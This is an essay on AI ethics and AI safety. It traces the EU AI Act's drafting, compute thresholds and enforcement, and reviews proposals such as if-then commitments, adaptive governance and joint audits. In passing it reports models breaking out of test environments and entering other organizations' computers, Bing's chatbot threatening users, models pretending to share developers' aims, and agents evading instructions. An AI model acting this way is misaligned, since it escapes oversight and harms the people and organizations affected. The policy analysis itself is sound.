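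In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) discusses how hard it is to assess a technology that keeps changing. The chapter begins with a woman in a café confiding in an old friend, a chatbot. The chatbot had become forgetful and shallow for a time, then recovered. An ethicist who assessed the friendship during the bad period would have reached a different conclusion from one who did so afterward. Klenk adds that people may come to depend on such systems before anyone has examined them properly, as in the Collingridge dilemma. So ethicists have reason both to publish quickly and to wait until the technology stabilizes, though it may not.

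Klenk proposes studying how people respond to the models, because those responses change more slowly than the models do. Generative AI encourages users to experience its output as if a person had produced it, even if they know otherwise. This is close to what Bender and colleagues wrote about imitation, and an ethicist can examine it without a theory of how the software works. However, the approach leaves out some large subjects. For example, Klenk sets aside existential risk because it concerns systems radically unlike humans.

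### Present-focused research ages too

Studies of existing harm go out of date for some of the same reasons. By 2019 the error rates in *Gender Shades* no longer described the three companies' products, partly because the companies had improved them in response to the study. News stories that still cite the old rates give a false picture of current software.

Laws based on such research can also fall behind the technology. New York City's bias audits suit software that scores or ranks applicants. They would probably not cover a chatbot that summarizes each application for the manager who makes the choice, even though the summaries could also be biased.

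Present-focused work has the advantage that an accurate record of harm stays true when the technology changes, whereas a failed forecast is wrong. If faulty police software leads to a man's wrongful arrest, replacing the software doesn't change what happened or end his claim to compensation. However, the case becomes weaker evidence about the systems in use today.

### Which claims last longer

These works give some support to the idea that claims about incentives and institutions outlast claims about techniques. Drexler's general account survived better than his technical expectations. Brundage and colleagues were right that attackers would want the same cheap and adaptable tools as everyone else. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that one laboratory's decision to withhold a model matters less if others release similar ones, and the same problem now complicates any plan to slow AI development.

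Claims about institutions can also prove wrong or become outdated. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues described AI research as a very open field in which scientists often published their code, but that no longer fits the companies that build the strongest models. Institutions also proved sturdier in the 2024 elections than some people had expected. Some technical knowledge, however, has lasted. Lazar notes that R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, has an architecture substantially similar to GPT-2's.

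Judging forecasts by whether they come true also favors broad claims. "Criminals will use AI" is almost certain to come true, but a bank can't learn much from it about what to do. A forecast that criminals will clone customers' voices is more useful but more likely to be wrong. Among the specific claims in these works, those about how people react to a technology seem to have held up best, but a few famous texts are too small a sample to establish a rule.

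Early work may still leave behind useful concepts and trained people after its analysis becomes outdated. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* built on staged release by proposing a neutral board to decide who could test a model early, so that auditors would not lose access for publishing unflattering results. Independent testing before release is still debated, long after concerns about GPT-2 faded. Several people who worked on the early reports also gained influence later. Amodei, who worked on the malicious-use report, went on to co-found and run Anthropic. Jack Clark, who worked on both that report and the one on GPT-2, was another co-founder.

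A concept can mislead people as well as help them, as the history of the term "stochastic parrot" shows, and someone trained on an old problem may keep looking for it. The later success of a few early researchers doesn't show that their early research made the difference, because people that interested in AI might have learned as much by studying systems already in use. If the main benefit of a forecast is what the forecasters learn, that is a reason to fund good researchers, but it gives governments little reason to act on the predictions.

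## The EU AI Act, drafted before generative AI

The European Union's AI Act is probably the best available test of whether a law can anticipate a technology. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT came out before it became law. The Commission wanted future-proof regulation, meaning law written to remain applicable as technology changes, for example by regulating uses and effects rather than specific techniques. In its summary of the proposal, the European Parliament credited it with "a single future-proof definition of AI".

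### Sorting AI by its purpose

The European Commission was responding partly to national leaders. According to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), these leaders had asked in October 2020 for action on AI systems that were opaque, biased, somewhat unpredictable and partly autonomous.

Officials modeled the law on product safety rules, under which a manufacturer shows that a lift or a toy is safe for its intended use before selling it. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their general behavior. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, had to meet requirements for data, documentation and human oversight. The draft required only disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and it added no duties for most other software.

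A large language model doesn't fit this design. The same model can write a birthday message, rank job applicants or explain a blood test, and its developer may not have intended any of these uses specifically. If the law considers only intended use, the developer has few duties, and most fall on the company that turns the model into a hiring product. That company may be unable to inspect the training data or correct a bias it finds.

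Negotiators noticed the problem within seven months. In November 2021, Slovenia circulated a new version of the first articles as chair of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) mentioned "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images, but it specified that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and that selling one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that built such a system into a regulated product would become responsible for the result, and the original developer would only have to cooperate "as appropriate".

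So a year before ChatGPT, European negotiators had considered general-purpose AI and chosen to leave its developers mostly alone.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenia's compromise | Mentioned, and exempt |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements would apply later, in a form the Commission would decide |
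| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Direct duties for developers |
| July 2024 | Final Act | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most advanced |

The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have influenced it much. According to the Council's press release (*Council of EU*, 2022), some high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose systems that could become part of high-risk ones. The Commission would decide how to apply these requirements after consulting people and studying the likely effects.

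American technology companies had argued that the duties should stay with whoever put a model to a high-risk use. According to a later report in *Time*, OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The European employers' group BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's work on the definition of AI and on high-risk systems, but feared that the Act as a whole would significantly limit the use of AI in Europe.

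The Future of Life Institute campaigned to have the Act cover general-purpose AI. In April 2023, a group that included Amba Kak and Timnit Gebru made the same demand, arguing that developers make decisions about data and design that their customers can't undo. Only weeks earlier, Gebru had publicly attacked the institute's letter calling for a pause. The AI ethics and AI safety communities wanted the same change to the law for different reasons, which suggests that their agendas don't have to compete.

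In June 2023 the Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative AI would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated and summarize the copyrighted material they had used in training. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany hoped their respective start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with the American companies. In December negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for a few.

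The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the final law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The law kept the 2021 design almost intact and added a chapter on general-purpose models.

### Duties for models and the compute threshold

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Some of the documentation duties do not apply to open-source models.

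Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies as a general-purpose AI model if its training took at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations, it can produce language, images or video, and it can competently do many different tasks (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A model that only forecasts the weather would probably not qualify.

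The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across society. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers must evaluate these models, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The European Commission can also add a smaller model to this category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

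A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, and the threshold spares small companies. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute, and reasoning models gain further ability from compute used after training.

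A fixed threshold can therefore become too low in one respect and too high in another. Suppose training the best model of 2023 took exactly 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act's threshold. If the computing used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, the best model of 2026 takes 64 times as many operations, and models well behind it still exceed the threshold. If better methods also halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer in 2026 can match the 2023 model with an eighth of the computing, 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and stay under the threshold.

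Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the purpose of the category. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), European Commission officials describe the category as covering the most advanced models at a given time, and they expect it to change as technology improves and society adapts. That is a reason to raise the threshold. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears, unless people have built defenses in the meantime.

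France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can change the number without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary, but the official text of July 27, 2026 still set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

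Setting a threshold too low is at least cautious, but it burdens smaller developers and the officials who have to supervise many models instead of a few.

### Documented harms and anticipated ones

Both approaches to AI ethics contributed to the Act. The table is a rough guide, since lawmakers often had several reasons for a rule.

| Rule | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Ban on collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases | Documented: Clearview AI had already collected billions |
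| Ban on social scoring | Mostly anticipated in Europe, with Chinese experiments as a warning |
| Requirements for hiring, credit and exam-scoring software | Documented bias and errors |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Documented: writers and artists had complained |
| Testing and risk reduction for the most advanced models | Mostly anticipated |

The Act's rules for hiring software show how closely present-focused and anticipatory ethics can work together. They draw on evidence from systems that had already treated people unfairly, and they require companies to assess new systems before selling them. The rules for advanced models are mostly about prevention, but the incident reports they require also provide evidence of actual harm.

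### Four ways to keep the law current

Lawmakers knew that some of the text would become outdated, so they included several remedies. The first was technology-neutral wording. Ojanen and colleagues note that the Commission's guide to lawmaking favors less prescriptive rules, which avoid locking in one technical solution. This worked for the definition of AI. The 2021 draft defined an AI system partly by what it produced, including "content", so the definition covered language models. The draft also listed specific techniques, but in an annex that the Commission could update.

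The draft's wording was neutral about how engineers build AI, but its risk levels assumed that companies sell each system for a particular purpose, so the neutral wording did not help the levels cover generative AI. Negotiators later added a compute threshold, which is far from technology-neutral.

The second remedy was to let the Commission change parts of the law itself. Besides changing the threshold, the Commission can add high-risk uses within the areas the Act already lists. It can't add a ban, so the Parliament and the Council had to amend the Act when "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, became common.

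Lawmakers seem to have learned from the trouble with relying on intended purpose. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers systems meant to make such images without the person's consent, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A general-purpose image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to make such images.

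Technical standards were the third remedy. The Act sets broad requirements, and European standards bodies were supposed to translate them into detailed engineering standards, which are easier to revise than a law. Companies that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the official standards by October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

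For those models, the Act relies on the fourth remedy, a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting, and the Commission published the code in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A code is quicker to write than a standard, but following a code doesn't give the same legal presumption.

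The code also reopened the argument about which harms matter most. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the third draft because it made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary". In the final version, companies that sign the safety chapter must always examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These are close to the priorities of the AI safety community. The members had a good point, since the Act's own description of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, but companies can test a model's hacking skill before release much more easily than its effect on democracy.

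### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Parliament approved the final version on June 16, 2026, and the Council approved it on June 29. It took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
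| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on nudification systems | None | December 2, 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late standards and on countries that were slow to set up their national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the rules should start even if the standards are still missing. Lawmakers could postpone the rules again.

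Some effects may last much longer than the delay. A high-risk system on the market before the new date is generally exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting them. Older discrimination and privacy laws would still protect rejected applicants.

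The delay didn't satisfy critics who think the Act is too demanding, either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. This is mostly right about the high-risk requirements, which companies will still have to meet, but less fair to the Omnibus as a whole, which added a ban and gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, more power over AI systems whose providers also developed the underlying model.

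### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, just after the news that OpenAI and Anthropic models had got into other organizations' computers. It can demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

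Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security and outside testing, and another for companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

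In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. In October officials were still reviewing the companies' replies to requests for information, which are an early step and don't mean that a company has broken the law.

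The Office is small for this job. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the European Commission's 140 AI Office staff work on AI safety. The experts in the 2024 Policy Delphi considered resources for enforcement the most important way to keep the Act up to date.

The nudification ban took effect on December 2, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on their services.

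### Did the law fail, or did it adapt?

GPT-3 had been available for almost a year when the Commission published its draft of the Act, and the Council mentioned generative AI that November. Yet the most important AI products of the decade didn't fit the categories of a law that the Commission had spent years trying to make future-proof. This can be read as evidence that lawmakers can't anticipate technology, but negotiators needed a greater willingness to impose duties on developers more than they needed better foresight. They found that willingness only after ChatGPT had made the subject popular.

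The more favorable reading is that the law adapted before it took effect. When models broke out of their test environments in 2026, the EU was about to gain binding powers over their developers, while the British and American governments relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. Those powers came from the chapter that negotiators added in 2023, largely to address harms that had not yet happened.

This reading is the better one, although the EU was lucky that its legislative process was slow enough for ChatGPT to appear while the Parliament was still working on its position. If the Act had passed a year earlier, the Commission could not have added the chapter on models by itself, and the EU would have needed a second law. Since the Act became law, the Commission has not changed the threshold, and the standards have arrived late. Lawmakers can still respond to a new harm, as they did with the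 nudification ban, but they had to amend the Act to do so.

The order in which the rules took effect is harder to defend. The requirements for hiring and credit software were in the original draft and address documented harms, yet they will start more than six years after the Commission proposed them. The duties for advanced models were added later and address mostly anticipated harms, but they are already enforceable. This order supports the distraction claim less than it appears to. The rules for models could start first because the Commission accepted a voluntary code in place of standards, and nothing in the official explanation suggests that work on advanced models delayed the other rules.

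AI agents may be the next technology to test the Act's design. In guidance written before the Omnibus, the European Commission called its thinking about regulating agents "only preliminary". The Act's chapter on models covers the developers of the models that agents use. But a manager can ask a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants even if nobody sold it as hiring software. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Act would probably make the employer responsible as though it had supplied a hiring system. Few employers could test an agent as thoroughly as the company that built it.

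## Proposals for combining the two approaches

Some proposals for combining the two approaches would let governments and companies act before they have full evidence of a harm, without relying too heavily on a forecast. Others would help the AI ethics and AI safety communities support the same policies even though they disagree about which harms matter most.

### Rules that gather evidence

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm, he argued that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a very high standard of evidence favors action on harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Companies also control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what went wrong.

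Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule sooner, because the reports supply the missing evidence. Without such a rule, companies may avoid writing anything down, since lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could help the other side in a lawsuit.

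The paper lists 15 goals for such rules, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the EU fully met nine of them in February 2025, while Britain fully met only one, by having a national AI institute.

The EU's requirement to report serious incidents is one combination of the two approaches already in force. In the AI Act, lawmakers set the compute threshold that largely determines which developers have to report. If the evidence comes too late to prevent one harm, a report may still help prevent the next. Reporting is useful for most harms but not for a catastrophe that nobody survives, where an assessment before release would matter more.

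Casper and colleagues describe their 15 goals as neutral between different risks. But ten apply specifically to frontier systems or their developers, so most would not cover a simple program that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits. New York City's hiring audits also show that a rule can produce little evidence if nobody checks whether companies obey it.

### Commitments with a trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise to take certain precautions if an AI model acquires a certain capability, and to delay the model if the precautions aren't ready. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give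 this person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%, its developer would have to reliably prevent users from getting such advice and make it very hard for terrorists to steal the model.

Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a less dangerous germ or written questions about biology. Developers can leave a margin for error by acting when these tests suggest the capability is near.

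People who expect such a model soon can support the commitment, and so can people who doubt it will ever exist, because they expect to pay for little more than the tests. Researchers who want strong evidence before governments adopt costly rules have proposed a similar blueprint that matches possible conditions to policy responses in advance. The publication Transformer noted that the blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments. Casper and colleagues consider the blueprint too vague to use.

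Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023, with triggers that it sets and judges itself. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was sometimes unsure whether a model had reached a trigger. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for certainty. This was a sensible response to late evidence, but it was easier because the company could afford the safeguards.

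In February 2026 Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It argued that less responsible competitors might take the lead. Karnofsky led the revision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, largely accepts the company's reasons. One was that if reaching a threshold had burdensome consequences, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. But Williams and Freund object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

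*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have already met or nearly met these triggers, so companies should pause. The essay chooses its triggers with hindsight, but it identifies a real weakness in such commitments, because people get used to each new capability and can then decide that the trigger should have been something else.

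Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. Such harms include much of what worries the AI ethics community, as well as Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks. The commitments are therefore more useful for reconciling people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive than for combining work on future and present harms.

### Rules that change with the technology

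Adaptive governance, an idea from environmental policy, means repeatedly revising rules as people learn how well the rules work. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) propose government committees that regularly consult outside experts, a faster procedure for adopting the committees' recommendations, and a register of AI incidents to inform the committees' work. They want this system to address both current harms, such as bias, and future ones.

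The EU AI Act's compute threshold is a good example of adaptive governance, because the European Commission can change it without a new law. Reuel and Undheim are therefore mistaken when they criticize the Act for having no way to update the threshold. The Commission also decides when the evidence justifies a change. If the evidence comes late, the old threshold stays in force in the meantime.

Officials can also use flexibility to weaken or delay rules, as the EU did when it postponed its requirements for hiring software. Frequent revisions give lobbyists more opportunities to influence the rules. Reuel and Undheim recognize that companies may capture the process, and they suggest regular review dates and published reasons for each change, which would at least make it easier to see who gained from a revision.

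### Preparing for harms that get through

Some preparations are useful whichever model turns out to be dangerous. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controls on models will become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

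They therefore suggest ways to limit the damage that a given AI capability can do. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's employees into revealing passwords. The company can make their contact details harder to find, which might prevent the attack. It can train employees to recognize the emails, so fewer attacks succeed. It can also keep some false documents on its computers, so that what the criminal steals is less valuable.

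The British government has adopted one resilience measure, a plan to use frontier models to search its own computers for weaknesses. Such work can begin without waiting for evidence of a particular danger, which is a big advantage when that evidence might come late. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested". *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a society could cope with advanced AI. Preparedness still requires some forecasting, because someone would first have to decide which shocks to prepare for.

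*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that governments may agree on strong international rules only after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety agreements, and the 2008 financial crisis led to new international rules for banks. The paper proposes that governments draft treaties now and define in advance, subject to democratic accountability, the conditions that would activate emergency powers. If the first convincing evidence of danger is a disaster, this preparation would make the response faster and probably better, but the response would still come too late for the first victims.

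### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

These measures do not depend on good relations between the AI ethics and AI safety communities, but they do need people to push for their adoption. Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that the two communities would have more influence if they acted together. They compare AI with nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced the subject to a caricature, and with genetic engineering, where scientists met in 1975 and agreed on safety standards.

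Stix and Maas propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do among people who have different reasons for doing it. Such an agreement made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They recommend this approach when a disagreement is hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent. For example, two people can support the same law limiting surveillance, one because surveillance harms people today and the other because a future government could use it to impose its values permanently.

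Stix and Maas also describe how such an agreement might fail. It can break down when circumstances change, because the partners never discussed how far it extended. It can end a debate that might have produced a better policy. It can also be so vague that it achieves nothing, as when everyone agrees that developers should be responsible. They recommend agreeing on something specific, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

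Baum suggested cooperation between the two sides in 2018. A summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute lists three opportunities: encouraging AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, doing technical research that makes both current and future AI safer, and supporting policies that address both. These suggestions are sensible but don't cover what to do when the two sides want different things.

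Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh pay more attention to conflict. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* describes four ways in which the communities can deal with their differences:

- Radical confrontation: they try to discredit each other.
- Disengagement: they avoid discussing the disagreement.
- Compartmentalized coexistence: they attend the same meetings but pursue separate agendas.
- Critical bridging: they state their disagreements openly and look for work they can do together.

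Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor critical bridging and think it is best to start with problems that both communities already study, such as those they found when they compared 3,550 papers. They don't expect the communities to merge or adopt the same values. They also think confrontation can be useful when it rests on careful research, because it can expose unexamined assumptions.

### A test case: independent audits

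Independent audits are a good test of these ideas because both communities have reasons to want them. Audits could give ethics researchers evidence of discrimination, which victims might use in court. Safety researchers could get an outside check on dangerous capabilities and on whether companies keep their if-then commitments. The table shows where the two communities would probably still disagree, although individual researchers differ.

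| Question | AI ethics community | AI safety community |
|---|---|---|
| What should auditors look for? | Unfair decisions and misuse of personal data | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control |
| When should they look? | Mainly while people are using the system | Mainly before release, or before the company uses a model internally |
| Who should help to design the audit? | People the system affects, as well as specialists | Mostly technical specialists |
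| Who should see the results? | The public | The public in part, since some details could help an attacker |

The two communities' research reflects their disagreement about who should help. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, while safety papers almost never describe doing this.

Stix and Maas's approach would help most with passing a law that requires audits, since each side could support the law for its own reasons. It would help less when officials then had to write the list of tests. Critical bridging suits that stage better because it requires both sides to discuss the list and perhaps design some tests together. Baum's joint technical research could supply methods useful to both sides. For example, a reliable way to find out why a model gave a particular answer might reveal either bias or deception.

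So far, governments have mostly kept the two kinds of audit separate, as in New York City's hiring law and the White House accord. This compartmentalized coexistence lets each side act without waiting for the other. But nobody has to examine a problem that falls between the two, such as an AI agent that gets around its instructions while screening job applicants.

### Power, money and limited budgets

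Cooperation between the two communities can hide a conflict without resolving it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside cases in which one community can gain only if the other loses, and admit that compromise may sometimes help companies look responsible without changing much. They also suspect that funding may divide the communities more than research topics do.

The AI safety community has much more funding, so in a joint campaign it can hire more staff, draft more of the proposals and have more say over which demands to drop. The present-focused side might fear a result like the EU's code of practice, which gave assessing risks to fundamental rights a lower priority than assessing catastrophic risks.

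Even partners with equal power would have to set priorities. Suppose an auditor has 100 working days, and thorough tests for bias and for weapons knowledge would each take 60. Both communities can support the audit and still disagree about which test to shorten. This is a small version of the distraction claim. The simplest solution is to pay for 20 more days, which a large AI company could easily afford, but a regulator might not have the staff to check the extra results.

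### Did joint coalitions change policy in 2025 and 2026?

There is little evidence that the two communities changed policy by working together in these years. A Utah bill, HB 286, came closest to combining their concerns. It would have required frontier developers to publish plans for safety and child protection, and would have protected employees who raised concerns. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, argued for it by telling lawmakers about a teenager named Adam who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) reports that a committee approved the bill unanimously, which suggests that a combined bill can attract broad support. The White House then called it "unfixable", although Fiefia and the president were both Republicans, and UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*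 (2026) reports that it never received a final vote.

Other states have passed laws on both kinds of harm. The Los Angeles Times article *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) describes new state rules on bias, automated management and children's chatbots, as well as an Illinois bill on catastrophic risk that borrowed from laws in California and New York. This shows that legislators can address both kinds of harm at once, but not that the people campaigning for these laws cooperated.

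Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws gave both communities a shared reason to object, since a federal override could remove protections that each of them wants. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* reports on a letter against one of these bills and names signatories including a large union, consumer groups and an environmental organization. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026) likewise describes opposition from union, civil rights and consumer advocates. The coalition was broad, but its best-known members were concerned mainly with present harms. Congress had not passed a national framework by June 2026, but leading Democrats and Republicans had also criticized a House proposal, so it is hard to tell how much difference the outside groups made.
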